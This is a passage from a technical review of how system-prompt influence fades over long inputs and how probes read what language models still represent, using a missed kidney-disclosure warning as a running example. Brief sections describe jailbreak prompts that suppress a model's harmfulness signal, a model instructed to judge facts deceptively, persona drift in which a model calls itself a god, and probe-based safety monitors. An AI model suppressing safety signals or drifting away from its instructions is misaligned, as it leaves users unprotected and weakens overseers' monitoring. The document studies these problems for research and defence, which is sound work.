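They also tracked the system prompt's attention mass in one head of the smaller Llama 2 7B. It stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Token count alone does not explain this pattern, because the uniform formula predicts a steady decline with every token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's own words point in similar directions to the system prompt's tokens, while the user's words introduce new directions. They prove a version of this for a simplified transformer, but they link that geometry to attention weights only by intuition. They also note that they had only observed drift and attention loss together. Chen, Wu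 and Hu have since measured attention loss in safety classifiers.

Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's attention mass $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights to compensate. With $k = 0.5$, a mass of 1% becomes 10%, and 0.01% becomes 1%. The formula sets no minimum share of attention, although *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the method as guaranteeing one. If the original mass shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the boosted mass shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/n^k$, but still tends to zero.

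For the same loss of general knowledge, split-softmax kept the model at least as close to its instructions, on average, as repeating the system prompt did. Repetition worked better in the later turns but used much of the context window.

### Measuring how fast a prompt fades

Attention mass measures how much weight a head gives a passage, but not how much of the passage's content reaches later positions. To measure the content more directly, Xiang appended the same text to two different prompts and compared the residual streams. One pair of prompts differs only in whether it was raining or snowing in Paris. Other pairs are paraphrases, translations or unrelated sentences.

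At a position $t$ tokens into the shared text, Xiang subtracts one run's residual stream from the other's at the same layer. Averaging the result over several different continuations removes the part of the difference that depends on what the continuation says. The remaining difference, the prompt offset, shrinks roughly as a power of distance:

$$\text{offset} \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

Uniform attention dilutes a fixed prompt with an exponent of $\alpha = 1$, so a tenfold increase in distance leaves 10% of the offset. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the same increase leaves about 25%. The table gives the average exponents for four kinds of prompt pair.

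| Model | Untrained, first layer | Untrained, last layer | Trained, first layer | Trained, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | not measured | 0.95 | 0.55 |

In the deeper layers of trained models, the exponents are mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. Training therefore makes the prompt's influence fade faster there than in a network with random weights. In Pythia-160m, this change began after roughly 0.3 billion training tokens.

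The size of the difference between two prompts affected the size of the offset, but not how fast it shrank. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for prompts that differed by one word. If this holds for warnings, a more emphatic warning would produce a larger offset that shrinks at the same rate.

The rate depends on sentence order as well as token count. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the shared text, the exponents in the deeper layers of Pythia-1b fell by 0.09 to 0.18, so the prompt's influence lasted longer. Xiang suspects that coherent text gives the model relevant recent content that displaces the prompt, but did not test this.

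The shared text was at most about 2,000 tokens long, so the data don't support extending the curve to 80,000 tokens. If an exponent of 0.6 did hold from 1,000 tokens to 80,000, about 7% of the offset would remain. But in the trained Qwen models, the fading had already slowed by 2,000 tokens. Xiang traced part of this in the 0.5B model to attention that rises and falls with distance.

### A bound too loose for real inputs

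Xiang also proves a limit on the offset. For a model with $L$ layers and prompts of at most $P$ tokens, the offset $\delta_L(t)$ at the last layer satisfies

$$\delta_L(t) \le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C_L$ depends on the model's weights but not on $t$ or $P$. The proof bounds the offset at each layer by three terms: the offset at the same position one layer down, the average offset over earlier positions in the shared text, and the prompt's direct contribution, which shrinks as $P/t$. The second term is the relay path, and each layer after the first can add one factor of $\ln t$ through it. In a simplified model with uniform attention, the offset decays at exactly this rate, so no proof could remove the logarithms.

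The theorem assumes softmax attention over all earlier tokens, attention scores with a fixed upper limit, and vectors that never become too small before the model normalises them. The limit on scores follows from the architecture, but Xiang checked the condition on vector size only for the sequences in the study. The theorem does not cover models whose heads attend only to a window of recent tokens, or models that scale their scores with input length.

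For trained models, the constant makes the bound uninformative. Dilution has to overcome the largest score advantage the prompt could have, so the bound becomes informative only when $t$ is much larger than $Pe^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In the first three layers of trained Pythia-160m, the median gap was 17 to 18, which makes $Pe^{\Delta}$ about 500 million tokens for a 20-token prompt. The gap was even larger in deeper layers. The logarithms also inflate the bound. Even with $C_L = 1$, it is about $10^{11}$ times $P$ for a 12-layer model at 1,024 tokens. Xiang acknowledges this and presents the exponents as measurements, which the theorem neither predicts nor contradicts.

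The theorem also compares runs that share the same later text. In a real conversation, the prompt influences the model's replies, which then remain in the input. When Xiang let models write freely, a classifier given only a few words of text around token 512 identified the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen and 84% for Pythia, compared with 50% by chance. It could not detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre.

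Similarly, if a kidney disclosure doesn't affect the replies about recipes and tax, the later text contains no trace of it.

### Direct and relay paths after training

Xiang also split the attention heads' output into contributions from the direct path and the relay path. In untrained Pythia-160m, beyond the first layer, the relay path accounted for 73% to 97% of the offset at the longest distances and barely faded, while the direct path faded at close to the rate expected from uniform attention.

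After training, how fast the two parts fade no longer explains how fast the total fades. In layers 6 to 11, the direct part had an exponent of about 0.4 and the relay part about 0.2, but their sum faded faster than either, with an exponent of 0.61 to 0.63. This can happen because the two parts increasingly cancel. For example, if the direct part is 10 and the relay part is −6, the total is 4. If they later shrink to 6 and −5, the total is 1. Each part has shrunk by less than half, but the total has fallen by 75%.

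Some of the cancellation comes from softmax itself, since any attention that leaves the prompt has to go to later tokens. Xiang concludes that only the sum is reliable in trained models. So even though the relay path accounts for about half of the offset in these layers, it may not carry half of the information.

### Cancelling the dilution

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang increased the attention scores of the prompt's tokens as the text grew longer. For a later token at position $q$, the added amount is

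$$s\,\ln\frac{q+1}{P}$$

At full strength ($s = 1$), the boost is almost the same as the advantage $b = \ln(n/P)$ that lets a passage hold half of a head's attention. As a control, Xiang gave a placebo boost to an equally long stretch at the beginning of the shared text. The rise in perplexity measures how much worse the model predicts text with the boost. The table gives the results for layer 11 of trained Pythia-160m.

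| Strength $s$ | Exponent, prompt boost | Perplexity, prompt boost | Exponent, placebo | Perplexity, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | no change | 0.65 | no change |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | +7.1% | 0.59 | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed the fading much more than boosting other text as a placebo, so general disruption of the model can't explain the whole effect. But the placebo also slowed the fading. At full strength in layer 6, it lowered the exponent from 0.56 to 0.34, about half the reduction from boosting the prompt. Xiang attributes this to the placebo text coming right after the prompt and already carrying information from it. Adjusting the boost separately for each head stopped or slightly reversed the fading, but raised perplexity by at least 140%.

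Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks. The experiment shows that the prompt's declining share of attention matters, but not why that share declines. A trained attention head may also have learned to prefer recent text, and a boost that grows with distance would offset both that preference and dilution.

Xiang then tested whether the boost also changes behaviour. When told to answer only in French, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct kept entirely to French in 31% of its 2,048-token outputs. A half-strength boost raised this to 94%. The 1.5B model started at 84% and reached 94% to 100%, depending on the boost.

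In the 1.5B model, however, a constant boost worked just as well as one of the same average size that grew with the text. Extra attention to the instruction helped, but this result gives no sign that it had to offset dilution. The boosts also raised the share of outputs that talked about the instruction in their second half from 19% to between 56% and 69%, although some of this was filler, written because the test forced the model to continue after its story had ended. In eight-turn conversations, the boosts raised the share that stayed in French throughout from 78% to as much as 91%, but this could be chance, since there were only 32 conversations per condition.

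Xiang is an independent researcher who ran these experiments on a laptop, with models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. The models used to measure the exponents had not been trained to follow instructions. The shared text was mostly Wikipedia passages unrelated to the prompt, although a small preliminary test with text written by the model gave exponents within 0.1 of the others. Even if a warning's average influence has weakened, a model may be able to retrieve the warning when a later question calls for it, because the question can create a query that matches it. Xiang's measurements do not include such a question.

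### Why early tokens can also have an advantage

Other theories predict that early tokens have more influence than later ones. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) bounded how much the model's final vector can change when one input token changes slightly. The bound adds up every route from that token to the output, weighting each route by the attention along it. In a five-token input with three attention layers, the first token has 15 routes to the last position, while the last token has only one. Over-squashing is the loss of information when so many routes end in a single vector.

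Barbero and colleagues tested this idea by asking Gemini 1.5 to copy a zero from the beginning or end of a long run of ones. The model did better when the zero came first, and was already failing at about 300 digits when the zero came last. The bound treats attention weights as independent of the input's content, so it doesn't account for a head's ability to search for a relevant warning. It is also an upper limit, so a token with many routes may still have little influence.

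Barbero and colleagues compare positions within one input, whereas Xiang compares the same prompt's influence at different distances. An early token can have more influence than later tokens and still lose influence as the input grows. Suppose two attention layers each average all the tokens seen so far. In a 1,000-token input, the first token contributes 0.75% of the final average and the 500th contributes 0.07%. If the input grows to 10,000 tokens, the first token's contribution falls to 0.10%.

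Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that this early advantage grows with depth. In a model made only of attention layers, the first token eventually supplies all the content. A warning at token 500 would not benefit from this. In many models, the first token is a marker that is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the conversation.

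Position encodings, which tell the model where each token is, can work in the opposite direction. One method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty $m$ from a token's score for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues calculate that the greatest total influence over $L$ layers then comes from a distance of about

$$x^* = \frac{L}{e^m-1}$$

For 32 layers, this is about 300 tokens back when $m = 0.1$ and about 3,200 when $m = 0.01$. The more common rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, favour recent text less strongly.

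In real models, the first token does not have all the influence. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) explain this in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* by the residual stream, which preserves what is already at each position. They measured how strongly each layer's attention changes the stream and used this to predict the influence of every input position. The predictions were often U-shaped, with more influence at the beginning and end than in the middle. Across 30 combinations of models and text collections, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory. Most tests used 256-token inputs, and they leave the link to retrieval failures for future work.

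Researchers disagree about how much of this bias comes from the architecture. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) found the U-shape in Qwen2-0.5B before training and through its first 100 training steps, and calls weak influence in the middle a structural inevitability. But when Wu and colleagues trained small networks, accuracy was U-shaped only if the training data favoured both ends of the input. Training can also largely overcome the bias on some tasks, such as the maths problems that Zhang and colleagues surrounded with prose.

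### Scaling attention scores with length

If the required advantage grows with the logarithm of length, a model could scale its attention scores by the same logarithm. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, proposed this method, which multiplies every score by $s \ln n$. A passage that originally scored $g$ above the other tokens then has an advantage of $sg \ln n$, and its attention mass becomes

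$$\frac{P}{P+n^{\,1-sg}}$$

When $sg = 1$, the passage's attention mass no longer depends on input length. The mass grows with length when $sg > 1$ and still shrinks when $sg < 1$. If $g$ is negative, meaning the passage scores lower than the text around it, scaling makes the mass shrink faster than before. Scaling therefore helps with a warning that a head already scores above the surrounding text. Xiang's boost can also help with a warning that the head scores too low, but only if the text to boost is identified in advance.

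Scaling can have a large effect on needle tests. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) compared a model with and without it. At 64,000 tokens, scaling raised accuracy from 1% to 100% for a single hidden passage, and from 0% to 83% for a version with several similar passages. On a task of tracking variables through the text, accuracy rose only from 0% to 21%. Even at 16,000 tokens, accuracy on that task with scaling was only 19%, so most of the difficulty had another cause.

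Too much scaling also causes problems. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified model, all tokens become alike with too little scaling, and each token attends only to itself with too much. The boundary is at $\ln n$, which the paper uses to justify the scaling in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending the context window. Some models in use therefore already compensate for dilution to some extent. Xiang's theorem does not cover scores that keep growing with length.

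Other analyses arrive at different scaling laws, from $\sqrt{\ln n}$ to $(\ln n)^2$. According to *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026), the right amount of scaling depends on how many competing tokens score close to the maximum. *AdaRoPE* (2026) adds that attention heads differ in how much scaling they need, so a single setting for the whole model is not enough.

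### Where the predictions differ

Dilution and a preference for recent text both predict that a warning loses influence as the conversation after it gets longer. Other changes to the input can distinguish them. The dilution column in the table assumes that competing tokens have equal scores.

| Change to the input | Dilution | Early-token advantage | Preference for recent text | Experimental result |
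|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the passage from the middle to the end, keeping the length fixed | No change | Less influence | More influence | Zhang and colleagues: large gain among worked maths problems, none among prose |
| Add text before the passage, keeping its distance from the question fixed | Less influence | Less influence | No change | Du and colleagues: accuracy fell by up to 20 points |
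| Increase the distance, but prevent the model from attending to the added text | No change | No change | Less influence | Du and colleagues: Llama's accuracy on an addition task fell from 97% to 47% |

None of the three accounts predicts all of these results. The different results for maths problems and prose depend on the content of the competing text, which theories based only on position leave out.

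## Probing for what the model still represents, by layer and position

Xiang's measurements show how much of a prompt's overall influence remains, but not which facts remain. The trace of a kidney disclosure could shrink to a small fraction of its original size and still be easy to detect if its direction stays the same. Probes can test for one fact at a time. The main weakness of asking a model to recite a rule is that the question can act as a reminder. Probes also avoid this problem because they add nothing to the input.

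### Training a probe

To build a probe for the disclosure, an investigator collects several hundred long conversations, half with the disclosure and half without. The model reads each one, and the investigator saves the residual stream at one layer and one token position as a vector $h$. The probe converts this vector into a probability that the disclosure was present:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

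Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, not the language model. It minimises the average penalty, where the penalty is $-\ln p(h)$ for a conversation with the disclosure and $-\ln(1-p(h))$ for one without.

If $h$ contains 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 adjustable values and can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred conversations, even a random one. Its accuracy is therefore informative only on conversations outside the training set, and near-copies must stay on the same side of the split. For this reason, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps all activations from the same question together. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) does the same with paired questions that ask whether A causes B and whether B causes A.

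The investigator also has to choose a layer and a position. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) chooses them by cross-validation, repeatedly training the probe on four fifths of the data and testing it on the remaining fifth. The layer that scores best out of many tends to score a little higher than it would on new data, so the final score should come from data that played no part in the choice.

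Repeating the procedure at every layer and position gives a map of where the disclosure is readable. A full map of an 80,000-token conversation in a 32-layer model would need 2.56 million probes. A more practical map covers only a few positions, such as the end of the disclosure, the end of each later message, and the decision point.

Training a new probe at each landmark tests whether the disclosure is present there in any linear form. A probe trained at one landmark and applied at the others can detect the disclosure only if its form stays the same, so where that probe fails, the model may still represent the disclosure in a different form.

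A probe should do no better than chance in two parts of the map. Vectors at tokens before the disclosure can't contain it, because information flows only forward. If both versions of the conversation share the same later text, the starting vectors at later tokens can't contain it either, because no attention head has acted on them yet. A probe that beats chance in either place has found some other difference between the two sets of conversations, such as their topic.

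### Reading the map for the kidney disclosure

Suppose the model recommends the dose on the packet. The table shows what different maps would suggest about the cause.

| Where probes detect the disclosure | Likely explanation | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The model never represented its meaning | The model represents it in a form that a linear probe can't read |
| Only in the first message | No head carried it forward | It moved forward in a different form |
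| In the first message and at "salt" in the recipe, but not at the decision point | A relay token absorbed it, but the decision point did not read the relay | The recipe itself differs, for example by using less salt |
| At the decision point, but only in middle layers | It arrived, and later layers removed it | Later layers changed its form |
| At the decision point, up to the last layer | Other signals outweighed it | The probe detects something related, such as a conversation about illness |

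Testing a probe on wordings it wasn't trained on helps to separate the meaning of the disclosure from its vocabulary. If a probe trained on phrases such as "severe kidney disease" also responds to "my eGFR came back at 22", it is probably detecting more than the word "kidney".

### "Know but don't tell"

Lu and colleagues gave models a list of 100 pairs of random codes and asked for the partner of one code. They trained a linear probe on each layer's last-token activations to identify the target pair's place in the list, such as pair 57. The probes could locate the pair even when the model answered wrongly. In a second task, the list held 30 documents, one of which answered a question. The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

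On the code task, the probes' accuracy rose through the early layers and was perfect by layer 13. Targets in the middle of the list took more layers to locate. On the document task, accuracy for a target in the middle fell after its peak. In both tasks, the probe at the best layer was more accurate than the model's own answers wherever the target was.

Lu and colleagues then compared the layer where probe accuracy peaked with the accuracy of the model's answers for each target position in lists of 35 to 50 documents. The model's answers were less accurate for positions where the peak came later. Perhaps a model that locates the target late has too few layers left to use it. But documents in the middle of a list may be harder both to locate and to answer from, so the correlation doesn't show that locating the target earlier would have produced the right answer.

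The gap between probe and answer is also partly due to the probe's easier task. The probe only has to pick one pair out of 100, which takes less than 7 bits of information, while the model has to copy a 128-bit code without a mistake. A model could therefore score below the probe even if it used all the information it represented. In the kidney example, a probe of this kind might show that the model represents, at the decision point, that the first message contains something important, without showing that it represents kidney disease.

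### Probing for the content itself

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) removed this mismatch by training probes to recover the answer. Each prompt assigns a word to each of two names, for example "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each assignment, and then asks for KEY1. The answer is always one of about 50 words, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

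With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right word in 20% of trials. When it gave a wrong word from the list, a probe on the last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time. So the content, and not just its location, can reach the decision point without determining the answer.

At 512 tokens, the model never answered correctly and the probe's accuracy fell to 39%. In a second task, a name is assigned several words in turn and the question asks for the first one. The probe's accuracy on this task fell from 35% to 12% over the same increase in distance. The original phrase needs revising because, at greater distances, these models also represent less of the information at the point where they answer.

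Halfway through the network, the probes recovered the right word in at most 8% of errors, so in these tasks the word becomes readable at the decision point only in later layers. The last layer feeds directly into the logits, so the right word may have been a close runner-up in many of these trials. In that case, the information would have reached the decision point but been outweighed.

Karim and colleagues describe the gap in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $V$ is the right word, $H$ the model's internal state and $Y$ its answer, then

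$$I(V;Y) \le I(V;H)$$

because the model computes its answer from its internal state. If a probe's output reveals more about $V$ than the model's answer does, the model has left information unused. For the 256-token trials, they estimate at least 0.45 nats (a unit of information) for the model's answers and 2.32 for the probe's, out of a possible 3.91.

The estimates are less conclusive than the inequality. The 0.45 is only a lower limit because wrong answers can be informative. A model that always gave the next word in the list would never be right, but its answers would identify the right word exactly. The 2.32 covers only the errors, and Karim and colleagues call it a proxy. The study's probing results also come from one small model given short, artificial prompts full of distracting words.

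*Inside-Out* (2025) found a similar gap between what a probe detects and what a model outputs for facts the model learned in training. Distance in the input can't explain that gap, so such a gap alone doesn't indicate a long-input failure.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

For a harmful request, the map needs at least two features, because a model may represent that the request is harmful without representing that it will refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for these features by comparing the last token of the user's message with the last of the few formatting tokens that chat software adds after it.

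They averaged the model's activations for harmful requests it refused and for harmless requests it accepted, then checked which average its mistakes resembled. At the end of the user's message, the activations for harmful requests it had wrongly accepted resembled those for refused harmful requests. At the end of the formatting tokens, they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. Within a few tokens, the activations had gone from reflecting the harm to reflecting the response, so a model can recognize harm and still fail to refuse even when very little text separates the two steps.

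The researchers note that the pattern at the second position could also arise if the model has misjudged the harm by then and its activations are still sorted by that judgement. To test this, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. They then added either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the model's activations on harmless requests. The harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The two directions therefore have different effects, although either can make the model refuse an ordinary harmless request.

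The choice of token position affects what can be read from the model's representations. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compared the formatting tokens and the last few tokens of the message, and found that representations of both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness only at the message's final token. The researchers had focused on the formatting tokens because removing them made models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

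Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found the same separation in five model families. They computed each direction by subtracting average activations, without training a classifier:

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{1} - \bar{h}_{0}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{1} - \bar{h}_{0} \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{h}_{1}$ is the average over examples with the feature and $\bar{h}_{0}$ is the average over those without it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and separated in the late layers. A probe at layer 12 would therefore have trouble distinguishing a model that represents the input as harmful from one that is about to refuse.

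Chua and colleagues also tested prompts designed to get around refusals. Some of these suppressed the harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt, but it reappeared during the first 32 tokens of the reply. They interpret this as the model recognizing the harm too late to change its reply. The signal's return is weak evidence that the model had the information all along, because by then the harmful reply is part of the model's input.

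The end of the prompt may also be the wrong place to probe in models that reason before answering. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, then five outputs from each chain. In all four models, outputs from the same chain agreed more than outputs from different chains did, so the reasoning affected whether the model refused.

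On prompts where the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning, the first sentence of that reasoning often determined whether a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs refused or complied. An opening that described someone asking for help with a crime led to refusal, while one that treated the request as the model's own puzzle led to compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually. A map of what these models represent has to include the reasoning, because a harmfulness signal present at the end of the prompt can still lose its effect during the reasoning.

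### Tracking activations across long dialogues

A probe trained on short prompts can become misleading as a conversation develops. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe in Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations in which the assistant took on a role. In one of these, about chakras, the assistant came to describe itself as a god.

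The probe still sorted basic science questions correctly. On questions about chakras, the topic of the conversation, its readings reversed, so true answers scored as false. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

One explanation is that the probe had learned to detect which answer the model would give, rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues tried to prevent this by including training examples in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model must answer every question wrongly. The probe's readings still reversed. But a role may change the activations in ways that an opposite-day instruction does not, and the study did not test whether the probed activations caused the answers.

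Length alone does not explain the reversal either. In an opposite-day conversation, a simpler probe trained without the opposite-day examples reversed within three turns, while long stories that were clearly fiction had little effect. The changes were weaker in the 12B model and slight in the 4B model, so tests on small models may understate the problem. In the kidney example, the main risk is that a probe trained on isolated disclosures may no longer be reliable once the conversation has moved into role-play or a dispute about the user's health.

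Context can have a similar effect on much simpler features. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, a probe trained on isolated words worked almost as well on words within sentences at an early layer, but did much worse at layers where each token's representation included more context. Training probes on long inputs is one remedy, but it made training 22 times as expensive in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). That paper also developed probe designs that generalize from short inputs to long ones.

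The subject of a conversation affects how much activations drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how closely Qwen 3 32B's activations matched its usual assistant persona over conversations of up to 15 turns, with GPT-5 playing the user. The activations stayed within the assistant's range in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well outside it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. A probe tested only on coding conversations might therefore fail in therapy-like ones, where users are most likely to disclose a crisis.

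Longer conversations can also make a model safer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven models up to 20 ordinary tasks before a harmful request. Llama 3.1 8B acted safely in 5.7% of cases when the harmful request came first and in 57.8% after 20 tasks. Gemma 4 26B improved from 82.9% to 91.8%. As the number of tasks grew, the activations at the start of the response moved across a linear boundary between safe and unsafe outcomes.

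Sun and colleagues report that this boundary classified outcomes with over 90% accuracy. But Gemma 4 26B acted safely in about 88% of cases, so always predicting "safe" would have been almost as accurate for that model. The results are good evidence against a general decline in safety as conversations get longer. However, the harmful request was always the latest message, so they don't show whether a model retains a warning from the first message.

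An exploratory experiment with Llama 3.1 70B suggests that compliance can break down suddenly. In 20 of the 21 dialogues where the model eventually broke its instruction, the change was sharp, most often around turn 10. But the experiment covered only 26 dialogues and recorded activations every five turns, which is not often enough to distinguish a sudden internal change from one spread over a few turns. All 12 safety dialogues ended in failure, so there were no successful ones to compare them with.

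The gradual decline that Gamage measured for bullet points could still come from sudden breaks. Gamage averaged over many trials, and the average would fall gradually if each conversation broke at a different turn.

Other work looks for harm that builds up over several messages. *NeuroFilter* (2026) tracks how the model's activations change from one turn to the next, since each message in an attack may look harmless by itself. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) applies a probe to the last token of each step an agent takes, to detect harm at that step and predict it at later ones. Both methods look for signs of harm in the model's current state, but neither tests whether that state still represents a particular early disclosure. Testing this would require running the same conversation with and without the disclosure.

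### Whether the probe or the model did the work

A probe's accuracy may come from what the probe has learned rather than from what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how to measure this using ELMo, an earlier language model. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kind of probe on those. The model has no reason to encode these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

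$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more complex probe was about as accurate on the real labels, but it could learn almost any labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a standard check.

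The selectivity check depends on the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its prompt-based method scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective method compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. A low selectivity score is therefore a reason to run more tests and does not prove that the model lacks the feature.

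For the kidney probe, the random labels have to be assigned according to something that recurs across conversations, such as which recipe the user asked for. Shuffling the labels of individual conversations is a weaker control, because the probe then can't memorise anything that would help on new conversations. With shuffled labels, the probe should score about 50% whatever the model represents, and a higher score mainly indicates that the investigator split the data incorrectly.

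A probe can also pass these controls by using a shortcut. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can seem to predict whether an answer is correct by detecting how hard the question is. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes that shortcut. *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that harmfulness probes can rely on superficial wording, and that tests on data similar to the training data often miss this.

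To rule out such shortcuts, *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) adds one probe trained only on the raw input and another trained on a randomly initialised model. The second control is especially important for long inputs because Xiang found that a prompt's trace barely faded along the relay path in an untrained network. A probe might therefore detect the kidney disclosure even if the model has learned nothing about kidneys.

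### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even a feature that the model represents may have no role in its decision. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They split the model's activations into thousands of simpler features, then ranked these by how closely each matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

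Removing 23 features that ranked high on both lists changed 10.5% of the model's answers, on average across five runs. Removing 23 that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 5.9%, and removing random ones changed 1.0%. The probe was therefore a poor guide to the features that mattered most, though better than chance.

In other studies, probe results did not match what affected the model's output. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), removing the direction found by a falsehood probe changed a 7B model's output in only three cases, the same number as removing an unrelated direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects, where some activations affected the count although probes could barely read the count from them. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study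 in which, for 5 of 72 combinations of model and task, researchers could steer the output with a vector from which three decoding methods had failed to recover the answer.

If a propagation failure made the model ignore the disclosure, a probe should be able to find a signal that had no effect on the output. But a probe could also find such a signal if the model never uses it, even when the model gives the right warning. For example, a leftover trace of the word "kidney" at the decision point would not explain the failure if successful runs depend on a different signal.

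### Controls for "recognised but not propagated"

This claim has two parts: the model represented the disclosure's meaning early on, and that information did not reach the decision point. If probes still find it at the decision point, it did propagate, and the failure lies in how the model used it. For the kidney example, a convincing test would need the following controls:

- Each conversation has a twin in which an equally long remark about another condition, such as hay fever, replaces the kidney disclosure. Both twins stay on the same side of the training split, and some wordings appear only in the test.
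- All text after the disclosure is identical in both twins, as in Xiang's experiments, so that the probe can't pick up a difference in the assistant's replies.
- The early probe beats the same kind of probe trained on random labels, on an untrained network and on the raw text. This supports the claim that the model recognised what the disclosure meant.
- The investigator trains separate probes at the decision point, using conversations of the same length and type, in case the form of the information changes with context.
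- The decision-point probe detects the disclosure in runs where the model does give the warning. Without this check, its failure in the other runs could simply mean that it is a bad probe.
- The study reports results for failed runs separately, since a high average could come mostly from the successful ones.

The number of failed runs matters because the second half of the claim depends on the probe finding nothing. With 100 independent test cases, a probe that scores 50% could have a true accuracy of about 60%, meaning some of the information had arrived. Even with thousands of cases, the result would rule out only information that a linear probe can read. Activation patching can test whether a missing signal matters without assuming its form.

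## Retrieval heads and what attention patterns reveal

A probe can suggest that the kidney disclosure never reached the decision point, but it can't identify which attention head should have carried it there. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and most of them rarely or never retrieve information from distant text.

### Heads that copy

Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads by checking which attention heads copy text from the input. In one test, they hid a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park in unrelated text, then asked the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. They used three such sentences, each at 20 input lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and 10 positions in the text, for about 600 tests per model.

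A head counts as copying a token if its largest attention weight falls on that token in the needle while the model is writing the same token in its answer. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

If the needle has 10 tokens, a head that copies six of them in one test, two in another and none in a third scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0, for an average of 0.27. Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its average score is above 0.1.

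Only about 3–6% of the heads in each model passed this threshold, and 45–73% never copied anything. Chat-tuned models used almost the same heads as their base models, but scores barely correlated between model families. An investigator therefore has to find the heads again for each family.

When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50%. With only a few heads masked, a model might mention the needle's sandwich but omit its park, and with more masked it made up an answer.

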